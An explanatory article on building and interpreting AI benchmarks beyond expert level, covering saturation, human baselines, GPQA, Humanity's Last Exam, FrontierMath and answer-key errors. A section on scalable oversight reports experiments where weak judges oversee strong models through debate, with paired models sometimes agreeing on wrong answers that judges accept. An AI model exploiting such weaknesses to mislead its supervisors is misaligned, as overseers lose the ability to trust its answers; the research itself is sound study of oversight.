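# Benchmarks harder than human experts: how to build them, score them and read them as AI passes human ability

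## What it means for a test to be harder than human experts can pass

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark builders have usually picked tasks that people, or at least specialists, do well, so that human performance sets the level a system has to reach. AI systems have reached that level on many of these tests. Some newer benchmarks therefore use tasks that most people, most experts or every living person would fail, so that they can still separate stronger systems from weaker ones after both have surpassed humans.

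### How a benchmark works

MMLU is a good example of a benchmark because it is simple and has all the usual parts. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many came from practice material for real exams. Each question has four options, and the answer key (the list of reference answers) marks one as right. A system's score is the share of questions on which it picks that option. Random guessing scores about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

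To interpret a score, readers usually want a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. MMLU comes with two human figures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored 34.5% without special training. No group of experts sat the test, so the expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate of how very strong exam candidates would score. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where they had no such number.

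The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, scored 43.9%. Less than five years later, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models scored above 90%. That left little headroom, which is the gap between the best current score and the highest score the benchmark can validly award. The highest valid score may be below 100%. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system with perfect knowledge of the subject scores 97%, and a system that scores 99% has matched some of the key's mistakes.

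A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) split this into two conditions: the differences between the best models are within statistical noise, and those models score close to the ceiling. They call it stagnation when only the first condition holds. For example, five models that all score about 20% have not solved the benchmark, and a better kind of model may bring back measurable differences between scores.

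For the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap. From this ratio, R, they compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores get closer together. They discount large tests by treating n questions as if there were only √n. Suppose the top five models score between 90% and 92% on a test of 10,000 questions, which counts as 100 after the discount. The standard error is then about 4 points, R is about 0.5, and the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation. Without the discount, the standard error would be 0.4 points, R would be about 5, and the index would be almost zero. By their method, 29 of 60 well-known text benchmarks were saturated. When they removed the discount, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, so the count depends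 on the discount more than the ranking does.

Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left people out of this definition. Models can reach human scores on a benchmark and still differ measurably from one another. A test is useful past the human level only if its ceiling is above the human baseline. On MMLU, the expert estimate is at most about ten points below the ceiling.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

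In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, above the Mechanical Turk workers' 34.5% but below expert level in all 57 subjects. Calling it superhuman because it beat those workers would have been hasty. Hendrycks and colleagues did describe models' results on GLUE, an older language test, as superhuman, but they added that the same models were well below human level at language understanding as a whole.

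"Better than humans" can mean better than the average person, the typical expert, the best individual, or everyone so far. The choice matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Chemists write a test of 200 questions, each knowing the answers to the questions they wrote. Five hundred ordinary adults, forty research chemists and an AI system take the test. The AI system scores 76%.

| Human reference | Where the figure comes from | Human score | Is the AI system, at 76%, above it? |
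|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | Mean of the 500 adults | 31% | Yes |
| Typical expert | Median of the 40 chemists | 62% | Yes |
| Best individual | Top scorer among the 40 | 84% | No |
| Everyone so far | All human knowledge pooled, question writers included | 100% | No |

A company could claim superhuman performance in chemistry by citing the first two rows, and a critic could dispute that claim using the last two, even though both would be quoting correct numbers.

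In the bottom row, people collectively score 100% because somebody knew the answer to every question, so a system can at most match them. The same is true of any exam whose answer key was written from what people already knew. To show that a system has surpassed everyone so far, a test needs questions whose answers nobody knew, or tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program run faster, where a system can beat the existing record.

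The third row is less reliable than it looks, because "the best human" usually means the best of the people who took the test. Adding a forty-first chemist would hardly change the median but could raise the top score to 91%. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

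Published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human ability across most mental work, also use different human reference points. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares it with the median human. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English. Its "expert" level begins at the 90th percentile and its "exceptional" level at the 99th. It reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans, and gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than the world's top scientists can.

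Burnell and colleagues instead propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This sample is sensible for judging general ability but poor for judging expertise. Research chemists make up far less than one adult in a hundred, so a system could reach the 99th percentile of this sample on a chemistry test and still be worse than an ordinary research chemist.

### Hard for models, hard for people, unsolved by anyone

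The word "difficult" needs to be used as carefully as "superhuman", because a difficult question may be hard for AI models, hard for people, or one that no one has ever solved. Any of these can be true without the other two.

Some tasks are hard for AI models but easy for people. In the spring of 2026, staff at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step of the manual first used each part. Top models got around 40%, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). There was no strong human baseline, but light experiments suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour, and it doesn't require a doctorate. A test made of such tasks can rank models, but a high score would show that a system had caught up with people, not that it had surpassed human experts.

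The reverse case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got only 34% right, even with over half an hour on average of unrestricted web access. The questions are still as hard for outsiders but no longer for the leading models, and Epoch AI described GPQA in May 2026 as clearly saturated.

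A question that nobody has answered may still be easy. Almost certainly, no one has ever added up a given list of forty random seven-digit numbers, but a patient schoolchild could do it. An unsolved problem becomes interesting as a test when capable people have tried to solve it and failed. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics, the contributing mathematicians estimated how many colleagues had made a serious attempt at each problem. The estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100, so the word "unsolved" covers a wide range of obstacles.

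A problem that people have not solved is not necessarily hard for models. Epoch did not select its problems for being difficult for AI. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that by spring 2026 three different models had solved one of the easier ones, one after another. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treated it as established that AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. An open problem may also have no solution of the kind requested, in which case everyone fails it regardless of ability.

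Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, shows how easily readers can confuse difficulty for models with difficulty for people. Its makers kept a question only if leading models of the time failed it, a rule known as a model filter. Early scores were therefore very low, which Phan and colleagues say was partly by design. The filter shows that the questions were hard for those models at that time. How hard they are for people has to be measured separately.

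### The classic recipe and what replaces it

For years, most tests of reasoning shared one design. Epoch AI lists its four elements: the tasks are text only, the output is easy to grade, the work is short (several hours for an expert), and human experts do better than AI. In May 2026, Epoch called this design obsolete. It advises anyone building a new benchmark to give up at least one of the four elements, which takes more time and money.

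Dropping "text only" leads to tasks like the furniture parts. Dropping "short" leads to long projects, such as playing many games of Magic: The Gathering in a row to see whether play improves from one game to the next, or writing a C compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) as good as the ones programmers commonly use. Dropping "easy to grade" leads to tasks that can use judges from a field that already has them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions, and Epoch suggests trying the same with conference paper prizes and law reviews.

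The fourth element is expert superiority, and dropping it produces benchmarks harder than human experts can pass. In Epoch's words, these benchmarks "target well above human expert ability". Epoch names two sources of tasks for them, open problems and optimisation tasks. In an optimisation task, a system tries to make something faster or better and can continue past the human result.

This concession differs in kind from the other three. Some person can produce or judge a piece of furniture, a compiler or an olympiad proof, so a human expert can still decide what a good answer looks like. Once the tasks are beyond every expert, no one can write the answer key by doing the test. Epoch points out that grading can still be easy in some cases. One of its open problems asks for a polynomial with a certain property. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial has it, although no known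 technique can find one. Epoch has a financial interest in this option because it charges for access to the checking programs. But it recommends the other three just as strongly, and the argument does not depend on whose benchmark is used.

The best-known academic benchmarks since 2020 have gradually moved towards that fourth concession. MMLU drew on exams that people already sat. For GPQA, in 2023, specialists wrote questions designed so that a web search would not reveal the answers. FrontierMath followed in 2024 with new, unpublished problems from more than seventy mathematicians, as *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes. Humanity's Last Exam, in 2025, returned to MMLU's breadth of subjects, with nearly a thousand contributors and the filter against leading models. Every question in those four benchmarks had a known answer before any AI system saw it. In 2026 Epoch AI released the first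 14 of its open problems, which, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had solved.

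## Deciding whether such a test is needed: the arguments for and against

A test that experts would fail takes more time and money to build than an ordinary one, so its builders need a reason. They usually give one or more of four reasons: older tests have stopped measuring progress, governments and developers need warning of new abilities, researchers need material for studying how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, and some answers are worth having for their own sake. These purposes require different tests, and for some of them, questions that experts can answer work better.

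### Measuring progress once older tests are saturated

According to the measurement argument, a saturated test cannot show whether a new system is better than the last one, and systems keep improving during the months it takes to build a replacement. A builder who wants the replacement to be useful when it is finished must therefore make it too hard for current systems.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, reasoned this way when they created Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI published their call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), on 16 September 2024. In its copy of the call, CAIS said the aim was to measure how close AI had come to expert level, and noted that OpenAI's newest model had just performed at about the ceiling of the most popular benchmarks.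 According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the organisers finalised the questions in April 2025, more than six months later.

Scores then rose quickly. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) report that five models from before the questions became public scored between 2.7% and 8.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released later, scored 25.3%. A test with its difficulty set for the models of September 2024 would have had much less room to record that rise.

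The premises are sound, but using more questions is an alternative to using harder ones. Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 97% and 98% on a certain kind of question. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.6 points, too large to reliably detect a one-point gap. On 20,000 questions, it is about 0.16 points, and the gap is clear. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among larger tests, though part of this is because their index takes the number of questions as an input. Adding questions stops helping when errors in the answer key are the limit, because a larger test of the same quality has the same share of errors.

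Sometimes a saturated test needs no replacement. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores near the ceiling may mean that systems have mastered the task. For example, a pharmacy that wants software to read dosages off prescriptions needs a test of that task, and if several products reach the ceiling, it can choose the cheapest.

A harder test may also stay hard for less time than its builders hope. In the same sample of 60 benchmarks, 42.9% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, offers one explanation in an edited interview, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. When builders choose tasks because current models fail them, they partly select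 oddities that training happened not to cover. Later models are likely to do much better on these tasks even if their general ability has improved only slightly, just as the pupils with the worst marks on one test tend to do better on the next. Barnes prefers to define the range of tasks from first principles and accept whatever scores current models get.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends permanent, independent organisations that keep updating their assessments, since any fixed set of questions will eventually stop being useful. The measurement argument is therefore weaker than it first looks for a builder with money for only one test, because it justifies a harder test now and probably another in two years.

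### Seeing an ability before it is in wide use

The early-warning argument is that people can prepare for a dangerous ability only if they learn of it in time, and a test that current systems mostly fail can detect the ability while it is still weak. Barnes told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the gap between what AI companies have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen should not become arbitrarily large. *Humanity's Last Exam* was meant to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing risks and governance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months.

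The most direct way to measure such a danger is an uplift study, an experiment on how much more harm people could do with an AI system than without it. These studies can take months, and new models arrive faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes forecasting their results from benchmark scores, using the regression U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ. U is the uplift, and each BM is a model's score on one public benchmark. Each β, estimated from studies of older models, is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point increase in the corresponding benchmark score.

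This method needs a test with headroom. Suppose that, among older models, each ten-point rise on a virology test went with a four-point rise in novices' success at a laboratory procedure. If a new model scores twenty points higher, the method forecasts eight points more uplift without a new study. But if the older models already had the maximum score, the new one cannot score higher, and the forecast stays flat however dangerous the model is. A test that is far too hard has the same defect, because every model scores near zero. Humanity's Last Exam warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

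A warning test needs room for scores to rise, but that room need not be above expert level. For misuse, much of the important range is below it, because a system that helps a novice do what trained virologists can already do is dangerous even if it couldn't help a virologist. Humanity's Last Exam is poorly suited to this purpose anyway, because its rules prohibited questions about weapons of mass destruction.

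METR worries most about a different danger, that AI systems will do most of the work of AI research, so that progress suddenly accelerates and safety checks fall behind. Ability beyond today's experts seems more relevant here. But David Rein, a METR researcher, doubts that expertise is the main obstacle. In AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, Rein noted that AI systems are far better than one would expect at tasks that take people years of study, such as GPQA questions. Rein suspects that the bottleneck is closer to agency, roughly the ability to finish a long and messy piece of work. Rein compared this to multiplying ten-digit numbers around 1940. Machines soon became very good at it, though anyone who judged its difficulty by what human computers charged would have expected them to struggle for a long time. If Rein is right, AI systems could reach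 the ceiling of a test of very rare knowledge long before AI research speeds up, or the test could be of little use for predicting when it will.

Low scores are also weaker evidence than high ones, because a system that fails a test might have passed with a different prompt or better tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this sensitivity to prompts and examples makes it hard to prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability. According to the Singapore Consensus, current tests are in general not good enough to rule one out. A harder test can therefore reveal a dangerous ability, but a low score on it cannot by itself show that a system lacks one.

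### Practising supervision while the answers are known

GPQA's use as a leaderboard has obscured another of its purposes. Rein, who was also its lead author, said in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk that a major motivation was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully judge unaided. A supervisor who lacks the expertise a task requires needs some way to decide whether to trust the system's result.

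To test whether a method of supervision works, researchers need an answer key to check the supervisor's verdicts. The supervisor must also be unable to find the answer alone, because otherwise a correct verdict would not be evidence that the method works. Researchers therefore need questions that specialists can answer and skilled outsiders cannot, even with a search engine. GPQA was designed to contain such questions, and the outsiders' low scores suggest that it does.

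Researchers use hard benchmarks to test ways of helping weaker judges oversee stronger models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a larger set covering 285 graduate disciplines. They gave each question to two strong AI models and kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. Much weaker models acted as judges. Alone, the judges were right 19.6% of the time on average. This rose to 49.2% when they read debates in which each strong model had to defend its first answer for five turns, and to 62.1% when they read collaborative discussions in which the two models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their minds.

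The answer key also reveals problems with these results. Judges who read two independent arguments, with no exchange between the models, reached 57.0% accuracy, which is better than with debate. The more accurate model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time, so a judge who knew which model that was could have done better by trusting it than by using any of these methods. When the collaborating models agreed, the judges accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, which looks more like approving answers than supervising the models. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the two pairs usually agreed on the wrong answer. Without known answers, nobody could have counted these false agreements.

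The oversight argument is therefore strong, but it supports using questions that are just beyond the supervisor's ability and that some expert can answer. Unsolved problems are usually unsuitable, because no one can check whether the supervisor judged correctly. Saturation matters less here. If two leading models both answer nearly every GPQA question correctly, there are few disagreements to judge, but experimenters can use weaker models or instruct a strong one to defend a wrong answer.

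### Getting an answer that someone wants

The remaining argument is that taking the test can itself be useful work. If a system answers a question that matters to people who have looked for an answer and failed to find one, it has done something valuable, and no one has to infer from an exam score that it could. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for a benchmark of unsolved questions. It argues that exam-style benchmarks tend to be artificially difficult and of limited practical value, while benchmarks drawn from ordinary users' requests tend to be easy. Unsolved questions are often difficult, and they are realistic because they were asked by people who wanted to know the answer.

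Of the four arguments, only this one requires tasks that no one has yet done. But if the value lies in the solution, it is not obvious why anyone needs a benchmark, since a mathematician could give a system the problem directly.

Epoch AI answers that a fixed list of problems lets readers calculate a success rate. When a company announces five solved problems, readers cannot tell whether its system attempted six or six hundred. If everyone works from the same published list, the failures are visible too. Epoch also asks mathematicians how significant each problem is, so that an easy success counts for less than a major one. Although the success rate describes only the problems Epoch chose, and some mathematicians object to using open problems as test items at all, it gives readers information that a collection of announced successes does not.

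The argument is weakest when nobody wanted the answer to begin with. A benchmark builder can check this by asking who would use a solution and whether that person would still want it if it came from a colleague instead of an AI system.

### The test as a training target

Some critics within AI safety think that hard benchmarks make matters worse, because publishing one may speed up the development of the very ability it was meant to give people early warning of. Developers improve what they can measure, and when their systems fail a respected test, they learn where to focus their work.

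The first premise is plausible. Barnes says that AI companies create artificial training data aimed at particular benchmarks. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions* separately lists models released after its questions became public, because their developers had access to the questions. The evidence that attention makes a benchmark saturate sooner is less clear. After adjusting for benchmarks' age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant association between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports. They also found no advantage for private tests, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the matter.

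If the extra training raises the score without raising the underlying ability, it spoils the measurement but brings no danger closer. If it raises the ability as well, the score remains meaningful and the critics are right to worry. Defenders of benchmarks can reply that companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their systems at science and programming, so one more exam adds little incentive. That reply is convincing for a few thousand varied questions, but less so for tasks that a program marks automatically, because a developer can use the program to train a system through trial and error at very large scale. Rein considers it an open question how far such training carries over to messier work.

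Builders can limit the damage by keeping some questions or marking programs private, but only if they then use them. Humanity's Last Exam held back a private set of questions to detect overfitting, but Scale AI's leaderboard page reported no results from it.

### Exam questions, real work and experts' time

An excellent score on closed questions, which have a single correct answer, may reveal little about open-ended work. "Humanity's Last Exam", by Phan and colleagues, says that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not alone suggest that a system could do research autonomously. The first version of the paper described the exam as meant to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The *Nature* abstract calls it only an expert-level benchmark, and the article adds the hope that it will hasten a move to more open-ended tests.

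Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI's successes in research mathematics are consistent with this, because people or a computer can check a proof.

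Epoch AI defends closed reasoning tests by arguing that they help explain failures. Suppose an AI agent produces a bad analysis of a medical dataset. It may have misunderstood the statistics, or it may have lost track of which files it had already cleaned. Hard statistics questions can help distinguish between these explanations when the failed project alone may not. This is a good reason to keep such tests for diagnosis, but not to substitute them for watching systems do the work.

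A related objection is that writing such a test takes time that experts might have spent on tasks from their own jobs. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models couldn't answer, and 2,500 questions were kept. Barnes would rather use diverse, difficult, realistic tasks that take a long time, reasoning that a system that completes them from start to finish must have the necessary abilities. Rein says in the AXRP interview that success on a real task is easy to interpret, although it gives less detail about which skill was responsible.

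Realistic tasks are also expensive. Rein estimated that paying people to complete METR's main set of tasks, to measure how long each one takes, cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly a few hundred thousand. Creating the tasks cost even more. Longer tasks require people with rarer expertise, who charge more and fail the tasks more often. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam is therefore not obviously extravagant. But someone who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job should first pay to test it on tasks from that job, and turn to exam questions if the results need explaining.

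### Whether anyone will act on the score

Kapoor and colleagues disagree more broadly with people who focus on AI's abilities above all else. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on technical progress. They want serious reform of institutions, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

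Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and a superhuman score on a chemistry benchmark would not shorten them. A health ministry would learn more from studying whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing, and which rules hinder that.

Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, reaches a partly similar conclusion. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argued that the safety community should stop pursuing pre-deployment evaluations and put more effort into building expert oversight and speeding up AI governance.

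Measurement is still useful, and Kapoor and colleagues agree. They plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which they hope will give early warnings. They dispute where additional time and money would do the most good. That depends on whether someone is ready to act on the result, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the same condition for evaluation in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that policymakers should combine benchmark thresholds with evidence about a system's behaviour and about whether outsiders can audit it.

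Builders can apply this condition before writing any questions. They can name the person who will read the score and write down what that person would do if it were 20% and if it were 80%. If the two answers are the same, the money is better spent elsewhere.

### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | Is a test beyond expert ability the right instrument? | What would serve better if not |
|---|---|---|
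| Rank the newest systems | Yes, if the best existing tests are saturated and their answer keys are the limit | A larger or refreshed test at the present difficulty |
| Decide whether a system can do a fixed job | No | A valid test of that job, which good systems should saturate |
| Warn of misuse by people without expertise | Usually not | Uplift studies, with forecasts from relevant benchmarks between studies |
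| Warn that AI may soon speed up AI research | In part, as one signal among several | Long, open-ended research projects that experts judge |
| Try out methods of supervising AI | No; the questions should defeat the supervisor but not every expert | Expert-written questions with a reliable key, or worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors |
| Find out whether AI can add to human knowledge | Yes; the tasks must go beyond what anyone has achieved | – |
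| Find out why a system fails at practical work | Only if the work itself is beyond experts | Narrower questions on the skills that the work requires |
| Prepare institutions for AI's effects | No | Studies of adoption, bottlenecks and resilience |

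## Writing and filtering questions at the edge of expert ability

Builders of a test at or beyond expert level have to find questions that are hard because they demand great ability. A capable system may also fail a question because its wording is unclear or its answer key is wrong, so builders have to rule out these flaws.

### Ways to make a task hard

The simplest way to make a question hard is to ask about something few people know. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in the tail of hummingbirds supports. An anatomist who has dissected the bird can answer at once, but even a brilliant physicist can only guess. Questions like this measure how much specialist knowledge a system has absorbed but show little about how well it reasons. They also give a system trained on a large part of the written record an advantage over any one person.

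A task can be hard because it takes many steps of reasoning, even when every fact in it is well known. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete a 10-step argument about 90% of the time but a 100-step argument only about 37% of the time. Long problems therefore measure reliability and the ability to catch one's own mistakes, as well as insight.

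Builders can also write questions that combine specialties. Suppose a question about a medieval Arabic dye recipe requires both organic chemistry and medieval Arabic. If one person in 10,000 knows enough chemistry, one in 10,000 knows enough Arabic, and the two skills are unrelated, only about one person in 100 million can answer it alone. But a chemist and a historian might answer it together in an afternoon. A system that passes such a test has shown breadth that almost no individual has, but it hasn't necessarily outperformed a small team.

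The remaining method is to give less guidance. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, each with four versions of the instructions. The data, required outputs and scoring rules are the same in every version. In one project, a system receives snapshots of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict its later states. The fullest instructions (B1) include the equation that governs the pattern and a step-by-step recipe for solving it. B2 describes the type of equation and suggests suitable families of methods. B3 provides only the goal and the data, so the system has to work out a suitable model itself. B4 adds distractions to B3, including unhelpful hunches from imaginary colleagues and chatter about sports.

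Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and the agent software through which it works. The scores below are out of 100.

| Instructions | Average of the 18 combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" setting |
|---|---|---|
| B1: full method | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| B2: general approach | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| B3: goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| B4: as B3, plus distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered scores by about 22 points on average, and removing the general approach as well lowered them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems' main weakness is turning a method into a working procedure, more than choosing the method. That is plausible, but part of the drop may have another explanation. In the pattern project, the B1 instructions include the equation, which is much of what a system has to discover under B3. To the extent that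 other projects do the same, scores fall partly because the systems are no longer given part of the answer.

Scores also varied with the agent software. The model MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16.2 across the four versions with its own developer's software and 23.3 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scores show how much these systems depended on instructions, but Zhou and colleagues report no human baseline, so it is unclear whether a scientist would have done better.

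Withdrawing guidance makes a task harder without requiring a new answer key. The drop in score also has fewer possible causes than with the other methods, because only the instructions have changed.

### GPQA: difficulty measured against people

To separate specialists from skilled outsiders, Rein, Hou and colleagues hired people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, as they describe in the paper that introduced GPQA. Each question went through these steps:

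1. A specialist wrote a question with four options and explained the answer.
2. Another specialist in the same field answered it and suggested improvements.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A further specialist answered the revised version.
5. Three non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, tried to answer it. They could use the web freely but not AI assistants.

Question writers earned bonuses when specialists agreed with their answers and when non-experts got the questions wrong. Specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. Non-experts chose it 34% of the time. The main set has 448 questions. A stricter subset of 198, GPQA Diamond, consists broadly of questions that both specialists got right and most non-experts got wrong.

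Specialist checks are essential because non-experts would also fail a question with a wrong key. Suppose a specialist picks the keyed answer on 75% of sound questions but on only 10% of questions with a wrong key. If the builder keeps only questions on which two independent specialists match the key, 56% of the sound questions and 1% of the faulty ones survive. A pool that started with 5% wrong keys would end up with about 0.1%. Real specialists sometimes share a misconception, so the true improvement would be smaller, but still large.

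This protection limits how hard the questions can be. If most specialists would get a question wrong, two of them will rarely both get it right, so the procedure will probably reject it. The procedure is therefore good at producing expert-level questions but poor at producing harder ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam: difficulty measured against models

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam first tested each proposed question on AI models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists these as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without an image. Short-answer questions passed this stage only if every model got them wrong, but multiple-choice questions could pass if one model answered correctly, since it might have guessed.

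About 13,000 of the more than 70,000 attempts produced a question that the models failed, and reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then checked these questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. That left about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers they had trained approved the final questions, of which 2,500 became the public exam.

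The organisers offered contributors $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding more options.

After releasing the exam, the organisers also looked for questions that models answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one. They inspected these by hand and removed those that a web search easily solved. Leading models scored about the same afterwards. This check is narrower than GPQA's test of what determined non-experts could find online, because it covers only what the search models of the time could find.

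Phan and colleagues say that reviewers were not expected to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Apart from audits of samples, nobody but the writer had to solve a question before it entered the exam. The exam could therefore include knowledge that few people have, such as results from a contributor's own experiments. But it also depended heavily on each writer being right, and later checks of the answer key found many disputed answers.

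### FrontierMath: new problems with answers a program can check

Other mathematicians vetted the problems that Epoch AI collected for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. After a large correction of errors in June 2026, Tiers 1–3 had 295 problems and Tier 4 had 43.

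Epoch has published only twelve of these problems, so systems are less likely to have memorised the answers. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so a reader comparing its models with those of other companies should check which problems the scores cover.

A system answers by submitting a short program that returns the solution, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The program must run within 30 seconds. Because the solution is a definite mathematical object, a computer can compare it with the key, so no one has to mark an essay or a proof.

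The format also makes guessing difficult. According to Best of AI's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike*, a summary of a news report, a random guess must have less than a 1% chance of being correct. In Humanity's Last Exam, by comparison, 24% of questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on all of those would earn an expected score of up to about 5% on the whole exam.

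A question that is safe from random guessing can still be answered by an educated guess. Suppose a problem asks how many ways 50 objects can be arranged under some rule, and the answer is a 40-digit number that nobody could guess at random. A system could count the arrangements for 3, 4, 5 and 6 objects by computer, find a formula that fits, and apply it to 50 without knowing why it works. A correct answer shows that the system found the number, but in mathematics finding an answer is sometimes much easier than proving it.

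### How a model filter concentrates wrong answers

A model filter removes good questions that models can answer, but very few questions with wrong answer keys. The remaining questions can therefore have a much higher error rate than those submitted.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 5% of the keys are wrong. The filter models match the key on 80% of the 950 sound questions, leaving 190. On the 50 faulty questions, a model that finds the true answer fails to match the key. So does a model that makes a different mistake from the writer's. If no model ever matches a wrong key, all 50 survive, and the kept set contains 240 questions, of which 50 are faulty. As a share:

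0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21

The filter raised the share of wrong answer keys from 5% to about 21%, so a system that knew every correct answer would score about 79% on this test.

For other cases, let *e* be the share of submissions with wrong keys and *a* the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. The share of wrong keys after filtering is then *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

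| Wrong keys among submissions | After filtering, if models answer 50% of sound questions | If they answer 80% | If they answer 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

The error rate rises from left to right even though the writers are equally careful in every column. A builder who repeats last year's procedure with this year's stronger models will usually get a less accurate answer key.

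The assumption that models never match a wrong key is slightly too pessimistic. A model may share the writer's misconception or pick the wrongly keyed option by chance. If models matched 20% of the wrong keys in the main example, the final share would fall from 21% to 17%.

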